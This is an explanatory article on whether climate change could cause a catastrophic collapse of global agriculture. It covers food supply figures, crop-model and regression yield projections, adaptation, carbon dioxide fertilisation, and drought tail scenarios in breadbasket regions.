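# Climate feedbacks and the risk of catastrophic agricultural collapse

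## What counts as a catastrophic collapse of agriculture?

Climate change harms farming through heat, drought, floods and pests, and helps it a little where cold used to limit crops or where extra carbon dioxide speeds plant growth. Most research estimates the most likely outcome, which is that yields decades from now will be somewhat lower than they would have been without warming. A smaller literature in climate science, agronomy and the study of global catastrophic risk covers much worse possibilities, in which climate feedbacks push warming well past the expected level, a major ocean current shuts down, or several of the main grain regions lose their harvests in the same year. Researchers disagree about how likely these outcomes are. They also use "collapse" to mean different things, often without noticing, from a ruined harvest in one country to the end of civilisation.

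### How the planet warms

The Earth warms when it takes in more energy from the sun than it sends back to space. Climate scientists call a change in that balance a forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases produce a warming forcing, while aerosols, such as the sulphate haze from burning coal, produce a cooling one because they reflect sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by a little over 1 °C if nothing else changed.

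A feedback is a process that warming sets off and that then increases the warming (an amplifying feedback) or reduces it (a dampening one). For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. But a hotter surface also radiates more heat to space, so amplifying feedbacks ordinarily raise the final temperature without making it rise forever.

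Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the fast feedbacks have acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper that urged scientists to study the worst cases, quotes this estimate. The estimate mostly excludes slower processes, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost.

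Future emissions are a separate uncertainty. Modellers handle it with emissions scenarios, which are consistent sets of assumptions about population, energy use and policy. They convert each scenario into a path of greenhouse gas concentrations and give it a label such as SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5, where the last figure is the approximate forcing in 2100. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. SSP5-8.5 is the highest path in common use. Kemp and colleagues noted in 2022 that it had matched cumulative emissions so far better than the other scenarios, but acknowledged that this might change with cheap renewable energy and new policies. Even under a known scenario, the temperature would be uncertain. In the models behind the IPCC's last assessment, the hotter quarter of results under SSP3-7.0 is warmer than the cooler quarter under SSP5-8.5.

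A tipping point is a threshold past which a part of the Earth system keeps changing by itself, often abruptly or irreversibly. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling of the West Antarctic ice sheet in which irreversible loss begins at about 2 °C of warming, and returning to today's temperatures does not restore the present ice sheet. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth, is of more direct concern to farmers.

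Human activity has warmed the planet by roughly 1.4 °C since the late nineteenth century. The year 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5 °C, partly because of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the policies then in force would lead to about 2.8 °C by 2100. Kemp and colleagues, using older figures, gave a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C for the world's trajectory. They define "extreme climate change" as 3 °C or more by 2100, which is only slightly above the central estimate for current policies, so "extreme" describes the effects of such warming, not its likelihood.

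### How much food there is

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, measures food supply as the calories available to consumers, before households throw any away. According to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, the world average rose from 2,825 kilocalories per person per day in 2010 to 3,016 in 2023, the first year above 3,000. Europe had 3,490 and Africa 2,556. Aid agencies plan emergency rations at about 2,100. In theory, the world could lose 30 per cent of its food and still provide everyone with an emergency ration, if people shared the food evenly and wasted none. If a 10 per cent loss were shared evenly, each person would still have more than the African average in 2023.

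Cereals make up 42 per cent of these calories, livestock products about 16 per cent, and vegetable oils and oil crops 13 per cent. Crop scientists often say that maize, wheat, rice and soybean together provide around two thirds of human calories. That matches FAO's accounts only if the total also includes soybean oil and food from animals that eat maize and soy.

People eat only 45 per cent of the world's cereals directly, while livestock get 35 per cent. *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?*, by the climate non-profit Project Drawdown, calculates that livestock receive 40 per cent of the calories from all crops and return 5 per cent of the total as meat, dairy and eggs. Biofuels and other non-food uses take a further 15 per cent, which leaves the equivalent of half of all crop calories as food.

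The other half can serve as a reserve, so the harm from a harvest failure depends on who uses less. Suppose the world lost a tenth of its crop calories. If biofuel makers and livestock farmers absorbed the whole loss, people would eat less meat but have nearly as many calories as before. If they instead outbid poor households and kept all the grain they use now, the crops left for people to eat directly would shrink by about a fifth.

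Supply also depends on trade, which relies on a few exporters. About 20 per cent of cereal production crossed a border in 2023, up from 16 per cent in 2010. Oceania exported 68 per cent of its cereal supply and Europe 36 per cent (much of that to other European countries), while Africa exported 3 per cent. FAO lists eight major exporters of coarse grains such as maize, barley and sorghum: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Exports of individual crops are even more concentrated. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) singles out Russia for wheat, the United States for maize and Brazil for soybean.

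Stocks are the last buffer. In December 2026 FAO put the year's cereal harvest at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 per cent below the 2025 record, and expected use of 2,974 million tonnes in 2026/27. A month earlier, FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) had forecast stocks at the end of the season equal to 32.4 per cent of a year's use, or roughly four months' supply. That is slightly above FAO's early 2026 forecast for the previous season, which it expected to have the highest ratio since 2001.

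Other estimates of how long stocks would last are quite different, mostly because of how they are calculated. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate of just under a year if all production stopped. FAO's ratio compares stored grain with every use of grain, including feed and fuel. If people ate all of the grain and animals got none, four months of stocks would last eight to nine months. For wheat alone, Jehn and colleagues cite two to three months at the time of year when stocks are low.

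The location of grain stocks matters as well as their size. FAO forecast that world stocks of coarse grains in 2025/26 would equal 23.6 per cent of use, but that stocks in the eight major exporters would equal only 12.9 per cent of their domestic consumption and exports. Much of the world's stored grain is therefore in countries that don't normally export it.

### From a price spike to extinction

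Many people go hungry even with food supply at a record, so any scale of severity has to start from existing hunger rather than from zero. According to The New Nation's summary of the Global Report on Food Crises 2026, 265.7 million people in the 47 countries with usable data faced acute food insecurity in 2025. About 1.4 million of them were in the worst category, which the official classification calls catastrophe.

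A price spike is at the mild end of the range. When a harvest is poor or a government blocks exports, grain prices jump, and poor households, which spend much of their income on food, eat less or eat worse, even though total supply barely changes. FAO's monthly food price index stood at 132 in November 2026 (the 2014 to 2016 average is 100), up 5.4 per cent in a year, which hardly anyone would call a spike.

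A global catastrophic food failure is a food shortage that overwhelms the capacity of governments and companies to respond, so that it calls for extraordinary intervention. Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues introduced the term in *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (2025). Such a failure comes on rapidly, lasts for several years and removes 5 to 10 per cent or more of the global food supply. It can have any cause, and they list volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and the loss of trade or fertiliser alongside climate. Several of them work with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that prepares for such events. This is a reason to treat their probabilities with some care, though less so their definition.

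The global harvest of 1988 is the historical case that came closest to meeting the definition. It fell just over 5.5 per cent below trend when drought cut production in the United States by 29 per cent, at a time when that country grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories. This was the largest global shock that Jehn and colleagues, some of them also at ALLFED, found in FAO production data for 1961 to 2023. They converted the main crops into calories, fitted a smooth trend through the fifteen years around each date, and measured how far each harvest fell below it. They counted a shortfall as a shock only if output was also lower than the year before.

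The 1988 shortfall was large enough to reach the 5 to 10 per cent band, but Jehn and colleagues find no global catastrophic food failure anywhere in the record. By the definition they are right, since the shortfall didn't last and no global famine followed. Much depends on how long a shortfall lasts. Today's stocks would on paper cover a 10 per cent shortfall for three years, though in practice nobody could draw them down to the last tonne or count on their owners to share. A shortfall at the lower end of the definition looks survivable with competent management, but a loss of 20 or 30 per cent for several years would meet the same definition and be far worse.

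The most severe categories are defined by deaths rather than lost food. Kemp and colleagues define global decimation risk as the probability of losing 10 per cent or more of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. The threshold for global catastrophic risk is 25 per cent. They call these thresholds "partly arbitrary"; 10 per cent is meant to mark a loss that has precedents, and 25 per cent a loss that has none. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, the thresholds are about 830 million and 2.1 billion deaths. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–61, among the deadliest on record, killed tens of millions. The lower threshold is about six hundred times the number of people now in the catastrophe category.

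Civilisational collapse does not fit neatly on the same scale. Kemp and colleagues define societal collapse as significant political fragmentation or state failure, with a fairly rapid and lasting loss of capital and of the society's identity. Civilisational collapse would be such a collapse across most of the world. Mass death can follow from collapse but isn't part of the definition, and it can also happen without collapse. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but most of its kingdoms survived.

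Extinction is a further step, and a larger one than it appears from the percentages. A catastrophe that killed a quarter of humanity would leave over six billion people alive. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to reach every island, every cold valley and every group with a store of food, and prevent all of them from recovering.

Writers use "collapse" for events anywhere on this range. Jehn and colleagues found that Botswana once lost 80 per cent of its expected crop calories in a single year, which is an agricultural collapse by any ordinary standard but far too small to show up in the world total. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links demand for farm goods, through emissions and melting ice, to the collapse of the whole global food system. Bendell, a sociologist, describes a "global food system breakdown" in an excerpt from a book about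 the collapse of societies. There is plenty of evidence for collapses like Botswana's, but it does very little to support claims of a global one.

### The five steps to mass death

A scenario that starts with the climate and ends with deaths on the scale Kemp and colleagues have in mind has to complete a chain:

1. The climate changes physically, in a way that affects farmland.
2. Crops on that land yield less.
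3. The world still has less food after farmers and consumers have adapted.
4. Trade and stocks fail to get food to the people who lack it.
5. Those people die in very large numbers.

The probability that all five steps happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. If each of the last four steps had a 50% chance, one physical change in sixteen would end in mass death. Those odds are only an illustration, and the steps are not independent, since a shock bad enough to exhaust the world's food stocks also makes the final step more likely. Still, showing the first two steps and going straight to the fifth leaves out most of the argument. A multiple breadbasket failure, meaning poor harvests in two or more of the regions that grow most of the world's staple crops, could lead to global famine only through steps three and four. ALLFED's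 *How catastrophes impact access to food* skips those steps when it says that such a failure "could quickly lead to a massive global famine".

Yield losses are easy to confuse at the second step because they can be measured against different baselines. A projection that climate change will cut yields by 10 per cent by 2050 usually compares two futures, one with warming and one without, and farmers may harvest more in both than they do now. The shocks that Jehn and colleagues counted are sudden drops below both the trend and the previous year, and only losses of this kind deplete grain stocks quickly.

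Between the second step and the third, farmers can change varieties, sowing dates and irrigation, or plant more land in regions that escaped the damage. People can also eat grain that would otherwise be fed to livestock. Jehn and colleagues cite documented cases of this from both world wars and the Great Chinese Famine. The famine shows that this measure alone is not enough to prevent mass death.

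On the fourth step, Jehn (2025) concludes that the global food trade copes well with minor disruptions but is vulnerable to major ones. Its record of withstanding small shocks is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand large ones.

The fifth step can happen without the others. The World Peace Foundation's *Though Global Food Security Improves, Famines Are More Numerous* reports that the number of famines has grown even though, by UN estimates, the hungry share of humanity fell from 8.7 per cent in 2022 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. PEER, a network of European environmental research centres, lists six places where people were in the catastrophe category in 2025: Haiti, Mali, the Gaza Strip, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. All six had suffered war or serious armed violence, while the world had more food per person than ever before. Famine can therefore occur without a fall in global supply,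 and the emergency-ration arithmetic suggests that a moderate fall would not be enough to cause it.

Large-scale famine can also lead to further famine. Jehn (2023) describes a cycle in which a triggering event spoils growing conditions, kills or weakens farm workers, and disrupts the transport that brings food in. The next harvest is then smaller because labour is short, even if the weather has recovered.

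## What do ordinary estimates say climate change will do to crops?

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how warming will affect harvests. Some simulate how crops would grow in a warmer climate, while others compare past harvests with past weather and extend the pattern into the future. Both methods point to serious losses of maize, the world's largest crop. Their results for wheat differ even on whether yields will rise or fall. Neither method, as usually applied, projects a global collapse of farming.

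### Simulating a growing season

A process-based crop model is a computer simulation of a field. Its inputs are the soil, the crop variety, the sowing date, the fertiliser and the daily weather. Each day, the program adds that day's warmth to a running total, which determines when the plant moves from leaf growth to flowering to ripening. It calculates how much carbon the leaves take in, given the sunlight, the temperature and the carbon dioxide in the air. It updates the water in the soil, adding rain and subtracting what the ground and the plant lose to the air. When the soil is too dry, the simulated plant narrows the pores in its leaves, which saves water but lets in less carbon dioxide, so growth slows. The program then divides the day's growth among roots, leaves and grain. The yield is the weight of grain per hectare when the crop ripens.

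To estimate the effect of climate change, modellers simulate the same fields twice, once with recent weather and once with the weather a climate model projects for later in the century. They do this for every square of a global grid and add up the harvests.

The main exercise of this kind is the Global Gridded Crop Model Intercomparison, in which many research groups run their models on the same inputs. *Climate impacts on global agriculture emerge earlier* (Jägermeyr, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the latest full round, which used twelve crop models and weather from five climate models. The models were run under a scenario with deep emissions cuts (SSP1-2.6) and the commonly used scenario with the highest emissions (SSP5-8.5), with farming practice held constant. The table gives the average change in world production between 1983–2013 and 2069–2099, alongside results from the previous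 round, in 2014.

| Crop | 2014 round, highest emissions | 2021 round, deep cuts | 2021 round, highest emissions | Middle half of the 2021 results, highest emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | +1% | −6% | −24% | −38% to −7% |
| Wheat | +10% | +9% | +18% | −2% to +39% |
| Soybean | +15% | +2% | −2% | −21% to +17% |
| Rice | +23% | +3% | +2% | −15% to +12% |

In seven years, the average projection for maize under the highest emissions went from no real change to the loss of a quarter of the crop. Slightly hotter climate projections explain some of this, but most of it came from newer versions of the crop models, in which crops respond more strongly to heat and gain less from carbon dioxide. This is a large revision for a central estimate, and it may not be the last. In the 2021 round, the choice of crop model still accounted for 69 per cent of the spread in the maize results. For soybean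 and rice, model results differ on whether global harvests would rise or fall.

Jägermeyr and colleagues also estimated when the change would exceed the ordinary variation of the past. For maize under the highest emissions, their estimate was 2032. In the 2014 round, the typical result did not reach that point before the end of the century.

### Reading the damage from past harvests

The statistical method estimates the relationship between weather and yields from past records, without modelling how the plant grows. Schlenker and Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, collected maize, soybean and cotton yields for most US counties from 1950 to 2005. For each county and season, they estimated how long the crop had spent in each one-degree temperature interval. They then used a regression to estimate the change in yield associated with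 a day at each temperature, after allowing for rainfall, lasting differences between counties such as soil, and steady improvement in technology.

Yields rose gradually with temperature up to 29 °C for maize, 30 °C for soybean and 32 °C for cotton, then fell steeply. Replacing a full day at 29 °C with one at 40 °C lowered the year's maize yield by about 7 per cent.

Average temperatures hide this effect. A day that stays near 25 °C and a day that swings between 15 and 35 °C have the same average, but only the second includes hours that damage maize. When Schlenker and Roberts used the season's average temperature, they projected changes in yield of between −30 and +6 per cent by the end of the century under their fastest warming scenario. When they counted the hours of heat, they projected losses of 63 to 82 per cent under that scenario and 30 to 46 per cent under the slowest.

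Those are enormous numbers for a country that then grew about 40 per cent of the world's maize and soybean. They depend on a single climate model, on crops staying where they grow now, and on no benefit from extra carbon dioxide. But Schlenker and Roberts also had some evidence that farmers would struggle to adapt. Heat did about as much damage in hot counties, where farmers have had generations to get used to it, as in cool counties, where a hot year comes without warning. The temperature threshold for maize was also the same in 1978–2005 as in 1950–1977, although average yields had doubled.

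*When heat beats CO₂* (Schlenker 2025) reports that the regression accurately predicted the loss of roughly 25 per cent of yields across the US corn belt in the 2012 heatwave. This supports the estimate of what a hot summer does to today's farms, but it is weaker evidence about farms that will have had decades to prepare.

For a time it was unclear whether the process-based models handled such heat correctly. Schauberger, Archontoulis and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures*, applied Schlenker and Roberts's regression to simulated US harvests from nine of these models, as if the harvests were real. The simulated yields showed the same decline above about 30 °C, and each hot day reduced maize or soybean yield by up to 6 per cent. Nobody had written a 30 °C threshold into the models, so the agreement is some evidence that they handle such heat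 correctly.

The simulations also suggested that heat at these temperatures harms crops mostly by drying them out. Hot air draws water out of soil and leaves, and the plant closes its pores and stops growing. When Schauberger and colleagues gave the simulated crops all the water they needed, most of the damage disappeared, and records from irrigated counties showed no strong decline either. Irrigation could prevent much of the loss where water is available, but in Schlenker and Roberts's data US farmers irrigated only 18 per cent of maize land and 9 per cent of soybean land.

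### How much do farmers adapt?

Most projections assume either that farmers carry on as they do now or that they make the best possible choices. Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, tried to measure how farmers adapt. They assembled yields from 12,658 regions in 54 countries for six crops (maize, soybean, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum) that provide about two thirds of the world's crop calories.

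No dataset records everything farmers do to cope with heat, so the team inferred it from the size of crop losses. Suppose a very hot season cuts the maize harvest by 5 per cent in one region and 15 per cent in another. If the first region is usually hotter, the difference suggests that its farmers have found varieties, sowing dates or other practices that protect the crop. The team estimated how such losses vary with a region's usual climate, income and irrigation. To project future losses, they assumed that as a region becomes hotter and richer, its farmers will come to respond like those in places that are already that hot and rich.

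This approach captures practices that nobody wrote down, but it limits the projection to what farmers somewhere already do. Jyoti Singh, a crop modeller quoted in *Staple crops yields face 'substantial losses' in warming world* (Viglione, 2025), calls the study's reliance on past data a "big limitation" but praises the dataset.

Hultgren and colleagues find that farmers adapt, but not nearly enough to prevent losses. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* reports that world yields of the six crops would be about 8 per cent lower in 2050 than without further warming, whatever happens to emissions. They would be 24 per cent lower by 2100 under high emissions, and 11 per cent lower late in the century under moderate emissions. These figures already include adaptation, which together with rising incomes removes about a third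 of the loss in 2100 under high emissions and an eighth under moderate emissions.

Simulation studies tend to project smaller losses. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* pools published projections for maize, wheat, rice and soybean. The median yield loss is 6.2 per cent without adaptation and 1.6 per cent with it. The comparison is rough because the pooled studies cover different places and amounts of warming. Still, modellers seem to have assumed that farmers would adapt more than Hultgren and colleagues found in the historical record.

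Under high emissions, average yields in these estimates fall 41 per cent in the richest regions and 28 per cent in the poorest, whereas most research on climate damage finds that the poor lose most. Many regions with incomes in between lose around 18 per cent. US maize yields fall 45 per cent and US soybean yields about 50 per cent. Yields of cassava, a staple for many of the world's poorest farmers, fall by up to 40 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Rice benefits from warmer nights, so its global yield is about as likely to rise as to fall.

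Breadbaskets have large projected losses because their farmers have had little reason to prepare for heat. Farmers in mild climates plant the varieties with the highest yields, and hardier varieties usually yield somewhat less in an ordinary year. Viglione reports that under moderate emissions, adaptation reduces the projected loss in Africa from 16 to 11.6 per cent, but in North America only from 21.0 to 20.8 per cent. The regions that export most of the grain are therefore among those with the largest projected losses. According to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*, nine countries and regions grew 56 per cent of the world's wheat, 56 per cent of its maize and 73 per cent of its soybean in 2012.

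### What 3 °C would cost in calories

Hultgren and colleagues estimate that each 1 °C of warming reduces the world's harvest by about 550 trillion kilocalories a year. That is 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4 per cent of recommended consumption by their estimate. The loss is roughly 6 per cent of the harvest per degree.

At 3 °C of warming, the loss is 360 kilocalories per person per day, which Hultgren compared to everyone "giving up breakfast". FAO put the world's food supply in 2023 at 3,016 kilocalories per person per day. Losing 360 would cut that by 12 per cent to 2,656, which is slightly more than the average African supply now and well above the emergency ration of 2,100.

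The study's estimates of the loss per degree of warming, 550 trillion kilocalories a year or 120 per person per day, imply a population of about 12.6 billion. That is roughly the population at the end of the century in the study's socioeconomic scenario, SSP3. Shared among today's 8.3 billion people, the loss at 3 °C would be about 550 kilocalories per person per day, leaving 2,470.

The loss to consumers could also be smaller, because these are calories in the field, while FAO counts calories that reach consumers. In Project Drawdown's accounts, only half of crop calories end up as food. If feed and fuel use shrank in proportion, a loss of 550 calories in the field would mean a loss of about 275 calories of food.

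The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability plots the losses against warming since 2001–2010, when the planet was already about 0.8 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Three degrees on that scale is therefore nearly 4 °C above the late nineteenth century. The UN Environment Programme's estimate for current policies, 2.8 °C by 2100, corresponds to about 2 °C on the same scale and a loss of 240 kilocalories by the study's estimate.

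In all of these versions, the average person would still have more than an emergency ration. The average doesn't show who would go without food, but a loss of this size, spread over decades, would not come close to ending the world's food supply.

Projected losses are measured against a future without further warming, so harvests may still grow. Dwyer (2025), in *Global wheat yields would be ‘10%’ higher without climate change*, describes a study led by the Stanford researcher David Lobell that makes the same comparison for the past. Between 1974 and 2023, yields of five staple crops rose by 69 to 123 per cent, but climate change left wheat yields 8 to 12 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and maize yields about 4 per cent lower.

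If climate change cuts yields by 24 per cent by 2100, technology would have to raise them by 32 per cent to keep them at today's level, because 1.32 times 0.76 is about 1. That is less than 0.4 per cent a year. Keeping output per person at today's level as the population grows from 8.3 billion to 10 billion, on the same land, would require an increase of nearly 60 per cent, or a little over 0.6 per cent a year. Over the past half-century, the slowest yield growth among the five crops was about 1 per cent a year.

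Past growth in yields came largely from better seeds and synthetic fertiliser, and farmers can only make the switch to fertiliser once. If climate change cut US maize yields by 45 per cent, technology would have to raise yields by over 80 per cent to offset the loss. So under the central estimates harvests could still grow, but only if agricultural research keeps finding ways to raise yields.

### What does carbon dioxide give back?

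The two methods disagree about wheat. Under high emissions, the process-based models project that world production will rise by 18 per cent, while Hultgren and colleagues project that yields will fall by 30 to 40 per cent in China, Russia, the United States and Canada, and by 15 to 25 per cent in Europe. The process-based result depends heavily on the fertilising effect of carbon dioxide. When Jägermeyr and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 2015 level and changed only the climate, the typical model projected that production would fall by 15 per cent for wheat and 30 per cent for maize.

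Plants build sugar from carbon dioxide, which they capture with an enzyme called Rubisco. In C3 crops such as wheat, rice and soybean, Rubisco often picks up oxygen instead, but this happens less often when there is more carbon dioxide. C4 crops such as maize and sorghum pump carbon dioxide towards the enzyme, so they already have nearly as much as they can use. Both types also narrow their leaf pores when carbon dioxide is plentiful, so they lose less water.

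The best evidence on the size of carbon dioxide's effect on crop yields comes from open-air trials, in which researchers release the gas over plots in ordinary fields. *Needs and opportunities to future-proof crops* reports that at the concentrations expected for 2050 to 2060, modern varieties of rice and soybean yield about 30 per cent more when nothing else changes. Maize and sorghum yield more only in a drought.

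In practice, other conditions also change. *Crops and rising atmospheric CO2* (Ainsworth, Sanz-Saez and Leisner, 2025) reviews trials in which heat greatly reduced the benefit of extra carbon dioxide. Dry conditions could do so too, because crops that had grown larger early in the season used up the soil's water sooner. Plants also respond to abundant carbon dioxide by making less Rubisco, which reduces the gain somewhat.

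Crops also become less nutritious. Protein falls by 10 to 15 per cent in wheat, rice and several other crops, while zinc falls by about 9 per cent and iron by about 5 per cent in C3 grasses and legumes. Calorie totals don't include these losses. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that rising carbon dioxide has helped crops so far, but that heat and drought may soon outweigh the benefit. Lobell's study of the past fifty years found that they probably had already outweighed it for wheat, maize and barley, though not for rice and soybean.

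Regressions on past harvests can't show how much carbon dioxide has raised yields. Schlenker and Roberts explain that the gas spreads quickly through the atmosphere and rises smoothly from year to year, so its effect looks just like that of better technology. Taylor and Schlenker's *Environmental Drivers of Agricultural Productivity Growth* tries to get round this by using satellites to find small differences in carbon dioxide between US counties. One version of the paper estimates that each extra part per million raises yields by 0.4 per cent for maize, 0.6 per cent for soybean and 1 per cent for wheat. Carbon dioxide has lately risen by more than 2 parts per million a year, so it alone would be raising maize yields by about 1 per cent a year, which is very hard to reconcile with trials in which well-watered maize gains nothing. Despite these large estimated gains, Schlenker concludes that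 the harm from heat will outweigh the benefit of carbon dioxide for US maize and soybean.

The strongest published case for optimism is the economist Ross McKitrick's reanalysis of data from an earlier study. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost* (Moore et al., 2017) pooled about a thousand published yield estimates and found losses from warming in almost every location. The US government used this work to put a price on carbon emissions. In *Extended crop yield meta-analysis data do not support upward SCC revision* (2025), McKitrick recovered missing values, mostly for carbon dioxide, from the underlying studies, which raised the number of usable records from 862 to 1,222. With adaptation and carbon dioxide included, the average yield change was around zero or positive for all the main crops, even at 5 °C of warming.

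McKitrick's complaint about the missing data is fair. But the gains are not statistically significant, and adding the extra records changed the soybean result at 5 °C from a 50 per cent loss to a 4 per cent gain. That estimate is too unstable to give much confidence in either a loss or a gain.

A more basic problem arises for anyone interested in the worst cases. McKitrick works out how much carbon dioxide would accompany each amount of warming, with the formula

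C = 280 × 2^(T/S)

where C is the concentration in parts per million, 280 is the level before industry, T is the warming and S is the climate sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, 5 °C of warming comes with about 890 parts per million, so crops get a great deal of fertiliser along with the heat. If the sensitivity were 5 °C, the same warming would come with only 560.

McKitrick quotes average effects from an earlier analysis of the same data, in which crop yields fall 4.9 per cent for each degree of warming and rise 0.06 per cent for each part per million of carbon dioxide. For 5 °C of warming, these give a net gain of 12 per cent if climate sensitivity is 3 °C, and a net loss of nearly 8 per cent if it is 5 °C. McKitrick checked that the results hold for sensitivities of 1.9 °C and 3 °C, but a higher sensitivity would be more harmful. Strong feedbacks in clouds or water vapour would add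 warming without adding carbon dioxide, so the net gain estimated at 3 °C would not apply.

In 2025 the US Department of Energy claimed that rising carbon dioxide substantially benefits farming. Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about climate science, reports that 85 climate experts and the US National Academies each reviewed the literature and came to the opposite conclusion. The evidence mostly supports the reviewers for maize and for hot or dry regions. Wheat and rice in cooler or well-watered places do benefit, but how much is still uncertain.

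### What do the estimates leave out?

The usual projections leave out several things that would make the losses larger. The climate models behind them simulate a gradual weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation, so the harvest estimates don't include the effects of its sudden collapse. The projections are also averages over decades. A year in which several breadbaskets failed together would barely change the average for 2069–2099, though it could matter more to the people living through it than the entire gradual trend.

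These estimates also largely leave out pests. Jägermeyr and colleagues leave changes in where pests and diseases occur, as well as limits on water, for later work. A regression includes whatever damage pests did in past hot years, but not the damage from insects that spread to new places as the climate warms. Limits on water could matter more, because irrigation is the best protection against heat in the simulations. Farmers would lose that protection during hot periods where rivers run low or they have pumped out the groundwater.

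This research rarely accounts for farm workers. In crop models, heat doesn't slow weeding or harvesting, but people who do this work by hand have to slow down or stop on hot days. The lost labor would add most to crop losses in poor, humid countries, where machines do less of the work. The projections also leave out wars, which can keep farmers from sowing anything.

Other omissions make the estimates too pessimistic. Schlenker and Roberts assume that crops stay in their present locations, and Jägermeyr and colleagues assume that varieties and farming methods stay the same. But farmers would sow at different times, change crops and move production towards the poles. Jägermeyr and colleagues accept that such changes could substantially reduce the damage or even outweigh it. Modellers are beginning to include them. *Global Gridded Climate-Responsive Crop Selection* (Chevuru, van Beek and colleagues,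 2026) simulates the main crops with a range of varieties and sowing dates, so that others can test which combinations work in a warmer climate.

Hultgren and colleagues already count the adjustments farmers make on their existing land, but not any new land they plough. Higher prices would also encourage companies to breed new heat-tolerant varieties and lead some livestock farmers and biofuel makers to use less grain.

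Most of these helpful responses are slow. Breeding a new variety or clearing and draining new farmland can take a decade, which is fast enough to help with a loss that builds up over eighty years but far too slow to help with a bad harvest next summer. Ordinary estimates also leave out things that would raise the losses, including sudden events. They may therefore exaggerate the damage from gradual warming and still greatly understate the risk of a short, severe shortage.

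Moving cropland also contributes to climate change. *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions*, a 2026 modelling study, links falling yields to the clearing of forest and grassland, and that clearing to further emissions. This feedback is weak under low warming, but in a scenario with very high, unconstrained emissions, farmers clear much more land and cause detectable extra warming.

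## How does a tail scenario differ from an ordinary estimate?

A central estimate is the middle of a range of results, usually an average over many models. A tail scenario is a far worse outcome whose probability is low or unknown, but which nobody can rule out. Modellers can average the available results to get a central estimate, hoping that some of the errors cancel, but for a tail scenario they have to decide which of the bad results to believe, usually with no observations to check them against.

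### Four sources of a bad outcome

Emissions are only one possible source of a worst case, although people often use the term to mean the scenario with the highest emissions. The climate could be more sensitive than expected, so that moderate emissions cause a great deal of warming. Rainfall and winds could shift in ways especially bad for cropland, even if the planet warms only moderately. Society could also be so fragile that a modest loss of food does immense harm. Kemp and colleagues define societal fragility as the potential for smaller damage to grow into a global catastrophe through existing weaknesses, cascading failures and harmful responses. An export ban that turns a poor harvest into a panic would be one such response.

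An average across models under high emissions uses a pessimistic assumption about emissions and middling assumptions about almost everything else. Jägermeyr and colleagues' estimate of a 24 per cent loss of maize is such an average, and a quarter of their results for the same emissions showed losses greater than 38 per cent. The average is therefore a central estimate for one emissions path, and researchers dispute how plausible that path is.

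Averages can also hide what the models project. Suppose half the models project 30 per cent less rain for a region and half project 30 per cent more. The average is no change, which none of the models projects. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) warn of this problem for regional climate, because features such as storm tracks shift differently from model to model.

Another common approach is to use only the models with high climate sensitivity, but these are not necessarily the worst for cropland. Shepherd and colleagues report that a model's sensitivity seems unrelated to how its winds and storm tracks change per degree of warming. The lack of a connection also makes high sensitivity and a severe regional response less likely to occur together. If each had a one in ten chance, the chance of both would be one in a hundred.

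How a region's climate responds to warming can matter as much as the amount of warming. Zappa and Shepherd (2017), in *Storylines of atmospheric circulation change for European regional climate impact assessment*, compared different ways winds over Europe might change at the same global temperature. For winter drying around the Mediterranean and winter winds in central Europe, the gap between the mildest and most severe versions was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

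### The driest models at 2 °C

Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, did a similar comparison for the world's breadbaskets. In each of 42 climate models that the IPCC uses, they found the first 30-year period that was at least 2 °C warmer than 1851–1900. They counted a year as a drought if the soil in a given place was as dry as in the driest fifth of years in 1851–1900, so every place started with a drought in 20 per cent of years. For each model, they averaged the change in drought frequency over all the breadbaskets, and they used this average to rank the models from best to worst.

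Drought stayed about as common as before at one end of the ranking, but rose from 20 per cent of years to more than 70 per cent at the other. In 10 of the 42 models, drought at 2 °C of warming was well above the models' average at 4 °C. A planner who used the 4 °C average as a worst case would therefore prepare for less drought than nearly a quarter of the models show at 2 °C.

Chance explains little of this spread. When researchers run a single model many times from slightly different starting points, the results differ much less than they do between models. Most of the spread comes from differences in how the models represent the climate, so better models could reduce it.

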